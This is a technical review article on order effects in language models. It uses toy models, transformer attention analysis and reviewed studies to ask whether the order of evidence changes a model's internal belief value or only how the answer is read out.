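# Order effects in language model answers: does evidence order change the model's internal state or only how the answer is read from it?

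## What are order effects, and which parts of a language model could produce them?

An order effect is a change in a large language model's answer when the same items appear in a different order and the order should not matter. The items may be documents, observations or answer options, and they have to enter the prompt in some order because the model processes its input as a sequence. Researchers have measured order effects in multiple-choice tests, in question answering over retrieved documents and in models that judge other models' work. It is less clear where in the model these effects arise. A new order may change what the model encodes about the question, or the model may encode the same thing in every order but introduce a positional bias when it turns that encoding into an answer.

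In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) asked for the title of the film in which Freida Pinto played Usha Vance, supplied the same evidence in three orders, and got three different answers, one of them correct. They tested 18 models that accept images as well as text, using six orders per question. The most consistent, Gemini-Pro 3.1, gave more than one answer on 13.4% of questions, while the smallest, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, did so on 62%. Some of this variation could be noise, since a model may answer an identical prompt differently on a second run. For two Gemini models, they also ran a single order six times and subtracted the changes that appeared without reordering. A substantial excess remained, and only that excess counts as an order effect.

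### When order should matter

Independent observations are the cleanest case in which it should not. Suppose observations $e_1, \dots, e_n$ bear on a hypothesis $H$ and are independent of one another once we know whether $H$ is true. Bayes's rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid \neg H)}$$

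and a sum has the same value in any order. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory for AI agents that consult other sources, contains a short proof of the same kind: its estimate depends on the observations only through two sums. The general condition is exchangeability, which *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under every permutation of the positions. Exchangeable observations need not be independent. Balls that someone draws from an urn without replacement are not, yet every order of a given set of colours is equally probable.

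Retrieved documents and answer options usually belong here too. Ranked search results are a doubtful case because their order may carry information about relevance. Answer options should be compared by content rather than by letter. If the right answer moves from B to D and the model switches from B to D, it has chosen the same answer, so this is not an order effect.

Order should matter for instructions, narratives and any process that changes over time. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) contrasts two psychological experiments. In the first, participants repeatedly pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trial is independent. In the second, they choose between sums of money at different dates, and each offer depends on the previous response, so the experiment could never have produced a shuffled sequence. A good model of the participants should ignore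 order in the first experiment and respond to it in the second.

Shuffling a prompt can change more than the order of the evidence. Paruchuri and colleagues had to drop 52 of 70 items from one image benchmark because the question or the options referred to images by their position. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive an image together with a text contradicting it. Under an earlier protocol, which moved the task instructions along with the text, placing the image last reduced how often one model chose the image's answer by 28.6 percentage points. When they kept the instructions at the front and moved only the evidence, placing the image last increased it by 9.5 points.

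An order effect can also switch a model from one valid answer to another, which a score for correctness would miss. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used logic puzzles with more than one valid solution and reversed the order of each puzzle's possible values and of the matching lists of exclusions. In three models, the share of answers that gave the solution an ordered search would reach first under the new order rose by 42, 49 and 43 percentage points.

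### From the prompt to the answer

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) studies Google's small open model Gemma 4-e4b, which is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. One prompt from the study is convenient for following an answer through the model. It contains an official guideline recommending Agile, a team update recommending Waterfall (both are ways of managing projects), and a question about which to use. Each candidate answer is a single token, so the model produces its answer in one pass.

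The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. At this stage "Agile" has the same vector wherever it appears in the text. Information about position comes from the positional encoding. In the Llama and Qwen families, the model rotates the vectors of two tokens before comparing them, by angles that grow with their positions, so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens.

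The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the transformer holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. From the hidden states the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every token, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j$, with weights

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

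where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side. The model adds their result to the token's hidden state, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. When the guideline comes first, the hidden states over "Agile" contain nothing from the team update, while those over "Waterfall" can already reflect the conflict. When the update comes first, the reverse is true. The hidden states over the evidence therefore differ between the two orders by construction, even in a model whose answers never change. This difference matters only if it affects the quantity that the model encodes about the question, here the balance between Agile and Waterfall.

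Only one vector produces the answer directly: the final hidden state $h$ of the last token. The model multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row $w$ for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. In the standard design this gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Waterfall})}{P(\text{Agile})}=(w_{\text{Waterfall}}-w_{\text{Agile}})\cdot h$$

Any order effect on the choice between these two words must therefore appear as a shift of $h$ along a single direction. For a longer answer, the model appends each token it produces to its input and runs again, so its own words become further evidence.

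Document order can affect $h$ in several ways. The attention mask and positional encoding act while the model processes the documents, and may change what it encodes about them. The last layers, which convert a finished result into a word or an option letter, may have their own positional bias, which would be a readout effect. Between these stages, the question tokens gather information from the documents, possibly giving more weight to some positions than others. This step could count as encoding or readout, depending on where one draws the line between them.

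### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some quantity from a model's hidden states. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) applies linear probes to four models that judge which of two responses is better. Using activations from only one order of the responses, the probes predicted which verdicts would change after a swap, and they did so better than features available without looking inside the model. A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information, and the paper presents its results as strictly predictive.

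The logit lens applies the output matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. In the example, it would give a score for Agile and a score for Waterfall at every layer, and comparing the two orders might show the layer at which the scores start to differ. However, the output matrix is fitted to the final layer, so it can produce meaningless scores from an early layer that holds the relevant information in a different form.

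Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. A researcher runs the model on both evidence orders, copies a hidden state from one run into the other (for example, that of the last question token at layer 15), and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer moves towards that of the run the state came from, the state carried something that affects the answer. Unlike a probe, patching therefore tests what the model uses.

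### Primacy and recency

Primacy means that the earliest items influence the answer more than later ones, and recency means that the latest items influence it more than earlier ones. Both terms describe patterns in the answers and don't specify which part of the model produces them.

Fitch measured them with some care. She ran each pair of words in four versions, swapping which document came first and which word each document recommended. If $e$ is the log-odds of Waterfall over Agile, the position effect is

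$$s=\frac{(e_1+e_4)-(e_2+e_3)}{4}$$

where Waterfall comes last in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3. A negative $s$ means primacy. The model's standing preference for one of the words is the same in all four versions and cancels; in a pilot without this balancing, it had produced a spurious effect of 1.58 nats (units of natural logarithm).

Fitch found primacy in all ten wordings of the documents, tested with 13 word pairs, with $s$ ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. Because $s$ is half the full swing, moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds in its favour by about 1.4 in the weakest condition and by nearly 6 in the strongest. Only the headers and phrasing varied, while the disagreement between the documents stayed the same. With neutral headers, removing a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" made primacy stronger, which is evidence against the explanation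 that the model copies from that phrase. In the cleanest comparison, labelling a document as a guideline or as a fresh update moved the answer about four times as far as its position did. These results come from one small model and very short prompts, but they are enough to rule out quoting a single number for a model's primacy.

The direction of the effect varies, as does its size. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) placed one relevant text among irrelevant ones and asked 2,000 questions in each of five languages. They conclude that Qwen2.5-7B favours late positions and Llama 3 8B favours early ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their plainest prompt, which attached no relevance scores to the texts.

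| Language | Qwen, relevant text first | Qwen, last | Llama, first | Llama, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| German | 64.4 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 65.6 |

The evidence for Llama's primacy effect is strong. Qwen's recency effect is at most half a percentage point in three languages, or about ten questions in 2,000, and it reverses in Vietnamese. It is somewhat larger when averaged over all the prompts tested, some of which attached misleading relevance scores. It is safer to conclude only that Qwen lacks Llama's strong primacy effect.

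Early reports described larger effects. In the 2023 "lost in the middle" study, GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points of accuracy when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. Research in 2024 found that reordering the premises of a reasoning problem changes how often models solve it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests on newer systems in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. With 20 documents in English, accuracy varied across positions by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. On multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option from A to D produced average gaps of 4.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 20.7 for Qwen3-1.7B. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no gap.

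Order effects have also declined when models judge responses, though unevenly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the order of two responses changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for 2026 language models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. But *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that strong models asked to tell a sound research design from one with a planted flaw still often pick the sound one in only one of the two orders.

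Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no systematic effect of shuffling the options in a law-school admission test, yet small models changed their answer on 25 to 30% of items, about as often for the better as for the worse. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide hard legal cases, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first party 51% of the time, nearly an even split, but still changed its verdict in 11% of trials. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning also chose the first party 51% of the time, but changed its verdict in 58% of trials. Some of that instability would appear without reordering, since GPT-5-nano gave its usual verdict only 72% of the time even with no arguments to weigh.

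## What does each explanation claim, and can answers alone decide between them?

Both explanations are difficult to apply. The output matrix is fixed, so whenever the answer changes with the evidence order, the last token's final hidden state must also change. This seems to imply that every order effect is a change in what the model represents.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, report an order effect with nearly meaningless text. They fed Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings of the letters B and C and measured the log-odds between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. In four comparisons, they changed the order of the letters but kept the number of each fixed, and the log-odds changed by 0.32 to 1.85 nats. The final hidden state must have changed too, but that would be true wherever in the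 network the order first had an effect.

The opposite extreme, where readout begins right after the model looks up a vector for each token, is no more helpful. The model has not yet combined any of the evidence at that point, so every order effect would count as a readout effect. "Representation" and "readout" mean something only once we have said where one ends and the other begins, and which quantity we are tracking from one to the other.

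### The cut point and the belief value

The cut point is the layer and token position that a researcher chooses as the border, for example the last token of the question at layer 15. The belief value is the quantity that the model encodes there about the question, such as the log-odds of a hypothesis given the evidence. Write $b(\pi)$ for the belief value when the items appear in order $\pi$, and $r(\pi)$ for everything else that the remaining computation can use, including the hidden states over the evidence. The readout $R$ is all the computation that turns these into the answer $a$:

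$$a(\pi)=R\big(b(\pi),\,r(\pi)\big)$$

Suppose two orders, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, give different answers. The representation-level explanation claims that the belief value already differs at the cut point, so $b(\pi)\neq b(\pi')$. The readout-level explanation claims that $b(\pi)=b(\pi')$ and that the bias enters afterwards, through $r$. A readout that received only the belief value would give equal answers for equal belief values, so the readout-level explanation requires order to affect the answer through some route other than the belief value.

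In a real model, evidence order may change both the internal state and how the answer is read from it. If reordering moves the answer by 1 nat but the belief value by only 0.2, most of the effect arises after the cut point. Reporting both amounts is then more informative than choosing one explanation.

Moving the cut point can also change the conclusion. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models before and after fine-tuning rather than two evidence orders, but the same problem arises. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model, was poor at judging whether negated statements were true, and fine-tuning on example dialogues repaired its answers. To locate the repair, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the base model. At layer 12, the states over the statement itself transferred 82% of the repair. At layer 16 they transferred 33%, while the states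 at positions after the statement transferred 97%. From layer 20, the statement's own states transferred none of it. Comparing the statement's states at layer 12 would therefore suggest that fine-tuning had changed the representation, while the same comparison at layer 20 would suggest that it had changed only the readout. Laubrock cautions that copying states in this way shows where a difference is at a given layer but doesn't identify the computation that produced it.

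The location of the cut point also depends on the instrument used to find it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) applies a similar distinction to errors of syntax. In models trained to follow instructions, a probe could decode the relevant information about ten layers earlier than the output matrix could. Two researchers who each put the cut point where the information "first appears" could therefore place it about ten layers apart if one used a probe and the other used the output matrix.

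The belief value needs a name because one hidden state can encode several quantities. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. An observer with a uniform prior who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should expect heads next with probability

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, because the second is based on more evidence. The study presented the same 64 tosses to language models either as a full record or as a count. When both versions produced the same current estimate, the estimates usually diverged after sixteen more tosses, by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 in five of the six models that the researchers ran locally. Before those extra tosses, the two versions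 match if the belief value being compared is the probability of heads, but not if it is the weight of the evidence.

### Four combinations of belief and answer

For a fixed cut point and a named belief value, a comparison of two orders has four possible outcomes.

| | Same answer in both orders | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Same belief value** | No order effect | Readout-level order effect |
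| **Different belief values** | Hidden shift | Representation-level order effect |

A shift in the model's internal state is easy to overlook when the answer stays the same. Suppose a model counts the first item in full and the second at half strength, and the items contribute +4 and +1 to the log-odds. The belief value is 4.5 in one order and 3 in the other, but the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question both times. A readout with the opposite order bias could also cancel the shift exactly. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the same thing in every order.

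In the bottom right cell, the belief value and the answer may both change without the first causing the second, because the readout may not use the quantity the researcher measured. Testing for causation requires an intervention such as activation patching.

A researcher can also easily mistake information about order for a shift in the belief value. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states in standard transformers with random initialisation and ordinary gradient training. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six language models. Two orders of the same evidence are two different prompts, so their last-token states almost always differ, whichever cell of the table applies.

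Suppose the belief value is a linear function of the hidden state at the cut point, $b=u\cdot h$, and let $\delta=h(\pi)-h(\pi')$ be the difference between the states in the two orders. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that $\delta\neq 0$ is the normal case at the last token. The representation-level explanation also requires $u\cdot\delta\neq 0$. If $\delta$ is nonzero but perpendicular to $u$, the state encodes the order, but the belief value is the same for both orders.

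A probe that decodes the order therefore supports neither explanation over the other. The readout-level explanation also requires order information in the state, since the readout cannot favour the first item unless its input distinguishes first from second. A probe may still fail to decode the order, because the theorem guarantees only that the states differ, and the difference may be tiny or hard for a simple classifier to find.

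### Three toy models

Suppose two independent items of evidence bear on a hypothesis that starts at even odds. The first item to appear contributes $x_1$ to the log-odds and the second contributes $x_2$, where positive values favour the hypothesis. The correct log-odds are $x_1+x_2$ in either order. All three models below depart from this sum.

| | Belief value at the cut point | Readout |
|---|---|---|
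| Model 1 | $x_1+0.5\,x_2$ | Passes the belief value on unchanged |
| Model 2 | $x_1+x_2$ | Adds 1 towards the side that the first item favours |
| Model 3 | $0.75\,(x_1+x_2)$ | Attends to the text again and adds $0.25\,(x_1-x_2)$ |

The order effect in Model 1 is representation-level, because the second item has already lost half its weight by the cut point. In Models 2 and 3 it is readout-level, because swapping the items does not change the belief value. The next table gives the results for a strong pair and a weak pair of opposing items. Each cell shows the value when the positive item comes first, then the value when the negative item comes first.

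| | Belief value, items ±2 | Answer, items ±2 | Belief value, items ±0.5 | Answer, items ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Model 3 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | +0.25, −0.25 |

With the strong pair, all three models give the hypothesis a probability of 73% in one order and 27% in the other, a clear case of primacy. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) defines a finer measure, the exchangeability error, but it doesn't distinguish the models either. It is the total variation distance between a model's output distributions before and after two observations are swapped. With only two possible answers, this equals the absolute change in the probability of either one, which is 0.46 for all three models.

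The weak pair separates Model 2 from Models 1 and 3. Model 2's error is still 0.46, while the error of the other two falls to 0.12 because their bias shrinks as the evidence gets weaker. Even accept-or-reject answers, without a number, would be enough to tell Models 1 and 2 apart. If the items are +5 and −3 and the negative one comes first, Model 1 gives −0.5, which is a rejection of the hypothesis, and Model 2 gives +1, which is an acceptance.

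We can tell from Model 2's answers that its bias is a constant push towards the first item, but not where in the model the bias arises. Another model could include the same push in its belief value, encode $x_1+x_2\pm1$ at the cut point and pass that value on unchanged. Its answers would match Model 2's on every input.

Models 1 and 3 already stand in this relation. Expanding Model 3's answer gives

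$$0.75\,(x_1+x_2)+0.25\,(x_1-x_2)=x_1+0.5\,x_2$$

which is Model 1's answer. The equality holds for every pair of numbers, so no choice of items and no quantity of data on this question can separate the two.

The same construction works for any order effect between two items. Let $A(x_1,x_2)$ be any rule that gives an answer in log-odds, and split it into two parts:

$$S=\frac{A(x_1,x_2)+A(x_2,x_1)}{2},\qquad D=\frac{A(x_1,x_2)-A(x_2,x_1)}{2}$$

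The answer $A$ is the sum of $S$, which stays the same when the items are swapped, and $D$, which changes sign. One model could encode $A$ and output it, while another could encode $S$ and add $D$ in the readout. Both explanations therefore fit any pattern of answers to a single question. Averaging the answers over both orders gives $S$ for either model, but only the second encodes $S$ at the cut point.

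Data beyond this set of answers can distinguish the explanations. Copying the belief value from a run with one order into a run with the other order would reverse Model 1's answer to the ±2 items and leave Model 3's unchanged. A second question about the same evidence may also help, if it relies on the same belief value but a different readout.

Transformers can work like Model 3, whose readout goes back to evidence that the model has already summed up. As Laubrock points out, the last position can attend directly to the text at every layer, so a cut point in the middle of the network doesn't stop later layers from gathering evidence again. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that language models depend on this re-reading, and carry an answer forward without keeping track of how much evidence supports it. In the nine models they tested, the same 64 coin tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 new observations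 when written as a record and of 9 to 151 when written as a count. When the models first wrote the counts down while reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for either form.

Re-reading also makes the distinction between the models depend on the cut point. If we move Model 3's cut point to just after the second reading of the text, its belief value there is $x_1+0.5\,x_2$, and its order effect becomes representation-level. Models 1 and 3 could even describe the same network at two different depths, because they conflict only when applied to the same cut point.

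### An older version of the problem

Psychologists reached a similar impasse in the 1970s, in a dispute over whether people store mental images as pictures or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide it. In Anderson's scheme, an encoding step $E$ turns a stimulus into a representation, a process $T$ transforms it, and a decoding step $D$ produces the response. Suppose a one-to-one map $f$ connects the representations of one theory with those of another. The second theory can then use the steps

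$$E^*=fE,\qquad T^*=fTf^{-1},\qquad D^*=Df^{-1}$$

and every $f$ meets an $f^{-1}$ and cancels. The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus, and the same reaction times if corresponding steps take equally long. Differences in representation can thus make up for differences in process.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion. He listed five fallacies, including the claim that behavioural data cannot distinguish alternative models and the assumption that an invertible function connects their states. Both objections have some force here. Answers did separate Model 1 from Model 2, and no invertible function connects the belief values of Models 1 and 3, because Model 3's value is 0 in both orders while Model 1's is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Model 3 can imitate Model 1 only because its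 readout also has access to the text, so the impossibility result depends on how much we allow the readout to do.

One way to address this problem is to limit the readout. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a model's responses to several prompts to infer a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They note that this number could encode any behaviour if the functions linking it to the responses were flexible enough, so they require the probability of choosing an action to rise or fall steadily with the inferred belief. Under that restriction, beliefs inferred from some of the most capable models' responses ranked the remaining responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons.

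Their success shows that a simple readout can describe a good deal of behaviour, but not whether an order effect arises in the internal state or in the readout. If we fitted a separate number to each order, a readout bias common to all the prompts would shift that number just as a change in the belief value would. If we instead assumed that the answer depends only on the belief value, we would rule out Models 2 and 3 without testing them.

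Researchers who study animal perception face the same problem. An animal that must choose between two responses may favour one because it perceives the stimulus differently or because it prefers that response. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that either bias can shift the curve relating choices to stimuli, so a single curve cannot distinguish them.

Anderson thought that only decisive physiological data could settle the character of a representation, and he doubted that anyone would obtain such data soon. Language models are far more accessible than brains because a researcher can record and replace every hidden state. But part of his doubt still applies, because a hidden state is a list of unlabeled numbers, and showing that some combination of them is the belief value requires further argument.

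### What researchers mean by "belief"

The word "belief" has no settled meaning in this literature, and under some definitions the question is already answered. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the prompt. They calculated the probability of each option from the model's output scores and called this distribution the model's "internal belief state". In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This definition is reasonable for studying whether successive predictions are consistent. In a study of order effects, however, it would count every change in the output probabilities as a change of belief, which would rule out the readout-level explanation by definition.

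*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is less explicit. It places the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler and measures the model's "stated belief". If the stated belief doesn't change with position, the paper describes the belief as independent of order. In four models, the evidence had more influence when it came first. The largest effect appeared in a classifier, the only model in the comparison that doesn't put its probability into words. Putting the probability into words therefore cannot be the whole cause, but the effect could still come from the readout, since a classifier has one too.

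Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, takes the opposite position to Kim and colleagues, stating that the probabilities elicited from the model are not its internal belief. For each clinical case, the model divided its probability among 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses and a category for anything else. Ling's usage is safer because it leaves open whether the model's internal belief and its answer agree.

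The same study reports a large drop in accuracy that doesn't measure the effect of order alone. Reversing a list of six clinical facts, originally ranked from most to least useful, reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 44.3% across 100 cases. These figures average the accuracy of six diagnoses, one after each fact. For the first five, the two orders had given the model different sets of facts, so its diagnoses should have differed. Only the sixth diagnosis compares the same evidence in two orders, and the average doesn't show its accuracy separately.

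## How does the architecture make hidden states depend on order?

Only the causal mask and the positional encoding make a transformer's processing depend on a document's position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that the other parts, such as the feed-forward networks, process a token the same way wherever it appears. The mask and the encoding act in every layer, including those where the model is still combining the evidence, so they can give some items more weight than others well before the model produces an answer. This makes them the strongest candidates for a representation-level cause of order effects.

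### Counting routes through three tokens

The causal mask favours early tokens by giving their information more routes to the last token. Consider only the attention in a model with three tokens and two layers. In each layer, information either stays at its current token or moves to a later one. Information from token 1 can reach token 3 by three routes: directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through token 2. Information from token 2 has two routes, and information from token 3 has one, which is to stay there in both layers.

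How much these extra routes matter depends on the attention weights. Suppose every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After two layers, token 1 makes up

$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18}$$

of the last token's state. Token 3 attends equally to three states, and these consist of token 1 entirely, by half and by a third.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
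|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to token 3 in two layers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of token 3's state after one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share after two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Share after two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row includes the residual connection, which makes the example closer to a real transformer. This connection adds the result of attention to the token's existing state. If the two count equally, the last token's state retains much of its original content, and the middle token has the least influence on it.

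The row for one layer shows why the choice of cut point matters. Suppose the three tokens are items of evidence and the belief value is their weighted sum. After one layer, the weights are equal, so the belief value at token 3 is the same in every order. Primacy arises in the second layer, when token 3 attends to the earlier tokens again and receives token 1 both directly and as part of token 2. The effect is therefore readout-level if the cut comes after the first layer, as in the toy model that re-reads the text, and representation-level if it comes after the second. The mask can produce either kind of effect, and in a network with dozens of layers, a cut in the middle leaves many layers on both sides that mix information between tokens.

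### How rotary encoding favours nearby tokens

Rotary encoding has the opposite effect. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle $\theta$ per position. If a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ point the same way before the rotation, their product afterwards is proportional to $\cos((i-j)\theta)$, which is largest for neighbouring tokens and falls with distance until the two are half a turn apart. In the slowest pair, $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 of a radian, so a distance of 1,000 tokens reduces the product by only 0.5%, and a distance of 10,000 reduces it by 46%. Faster pairs can go through several full turns within a text, so they don't give a steady preference for nearby tokens.

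Another scheme, ALiBi, has a stronger and simpler effect. It subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the attention score, where $m$ sets the strength of the penalty. All routes from one token to another cover the same total distance, so each is discounted by the same factor, $e^{-m(i-j)}$. In the three-token example, we multiply the number of routes from each token by this factor. With $m=0.2$, the results are 2.0, 1.6 and 1, which favor the first token (primacy). With $m=1$, they are 0.4, 0.7 and 1, which favor the last (recency).

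Wang and colleagues looked for both tendencies in a trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by giving it 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They blocked attention between documents but kept the rotary encoding. Blocking generally reduced accuracy most when the relevant document came early, which suggests that the causal mask had been helping early documents. The remaining bias generally favoured late documents, as expected from rotary encoding, except at the very last position.

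### What the theories assume and predict

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out this competition for networks of any depth. Their model consists only of attention, without residual connections or feed-forward networks, and they assume that its weights stay bounded. Under ALiBi, the influence of a token $x$ positions back is, up to constant factors,

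$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

where $t$ is one less than the number of layers. The binomial coefficient counts routes, and for two layers it gives the 3, 2 and 1 of the example. Influence peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$, so adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. They derive a similar formula for rotary encoding, with a much gentler decay, on the assumption that the model uses only the slowest pair of dimensions and that queries and keys are nearly aligned before rotation.

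In their theory, with the mask alone, the first token's share of every state approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text contains. The softmax function never gives an unmasked token a weight of exactly zero, so information can always flow from earlier tokens to later ones.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a target among eight labelled items. Even when the correct item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items more than shallower networks did, with every encoding tested. When the correct item was always first or last in training, networks with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends, while a network with only the causal mask learned to favour the start but not the end. So training data can also create a position bias, but the architecture limits which biases a network can learn.

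Real models don't collapse onto their first token, and two theories from 2026 explain this by restoring the residual connections. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studied transformers before any training. Their weights are random, so queries have no systematic relation to keys, and attention is on average uniform, as in the three-token example. He leaves out feed-forward networks and normalisation. For $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of the prompt and 1 the end, is

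$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the weight is the same at every token position. With two or more, it rises without limit towards the start of the input. Residual connections add a spike of weight $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token, which makes the curve U-shaped. Here $\alpha$ is the share of each update that comes from attention, and $H$ is the number of layers. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the curve at this stage, because rotating a random vector gives an equally random vector.

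Chowdhury checked the prediction on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how strongly the last token's final state responds to a small change in each input token. The measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula, and removing the rotary encoding barely changed the curve. The U-shape remained after ordinary pretraining, and the ratio of its peak to its lowest point grew from about 100 to about 1,000. This is good evidence that the bias doesn't have to be learned, although the comparison before and after training covers only one model, with half a billion parameters. Chowdhury cautions that this sensitivity does not directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

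In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) assume that, averaged over many texts, a later token never puts a larger share of its attention on the start of the text than an earlier token does. They found this to be very nearly true in the trained models they measured. Under this assumption, they prove that more layers of causal attention shift influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end.

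The first token's influence is sensitive to how each layer weights the old state against the new information. With equal weights, its share in the three-token example rises from 32% after two layers to 73% after six, and the U-shape disappears. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that any fixed mixture eventually concentrates all influence on the first token, and that later tokens keep their influence only if attention's contributions across all layers have a finite sum. They also measured attention's contribution at each layer of real models. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between predicted and measured influence, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' attention-only theory, 0.60 with equal weights and 0.09 with the measured weights. Their theory also correctly predicted which way influence would move when they strengthened or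 weakened attention, in all 24 comparisons across six models.

Architecture still doesn't determine the direction of an order effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B both have a causal mask and rotary encoding, yet only Llama showed strong primacy in tests by Menschikov and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found opposite biases within one model family when models chose the better of two responses. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 was right 29.5% of the time when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second, while the 110-billion-parameter version scored 87.2% and 75.7%. Larger models usually have more layers, so this result fits the prediction that depth favours early tokens, but the two models also differ in other ways.

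None of the three theories establishes whether an order effect is representation-level. They describe a token's influence on the last token's state over the whole depth of the network, so they don't separate what happens before a cut point from what happens after it. That influence also need not lie in the direction that encodes the belief value. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open even whether their influence profiles are linked to failures to retrieve information from the middle of a text.

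### Recency by layer

Measuring individual layers might show where the imbalance arises. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used layer conductance, which estimates how much the hidden state at each position and layer contributes to the score of the predicted next word. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B by moving a window of ten words along a text so that every word appeared in every position.

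In early layers, the last two words accounted for 30 to 40% of the total, compared with the 20% an even spread would give. Their share grew with depth in all four models, and at the final layer the last word alone accounted for almost all of the total. Primacy was slight. The first two words accounted for more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, and their share then declined. Scrambling the words hardly changed these patterns, so they don't depend on what the text says.

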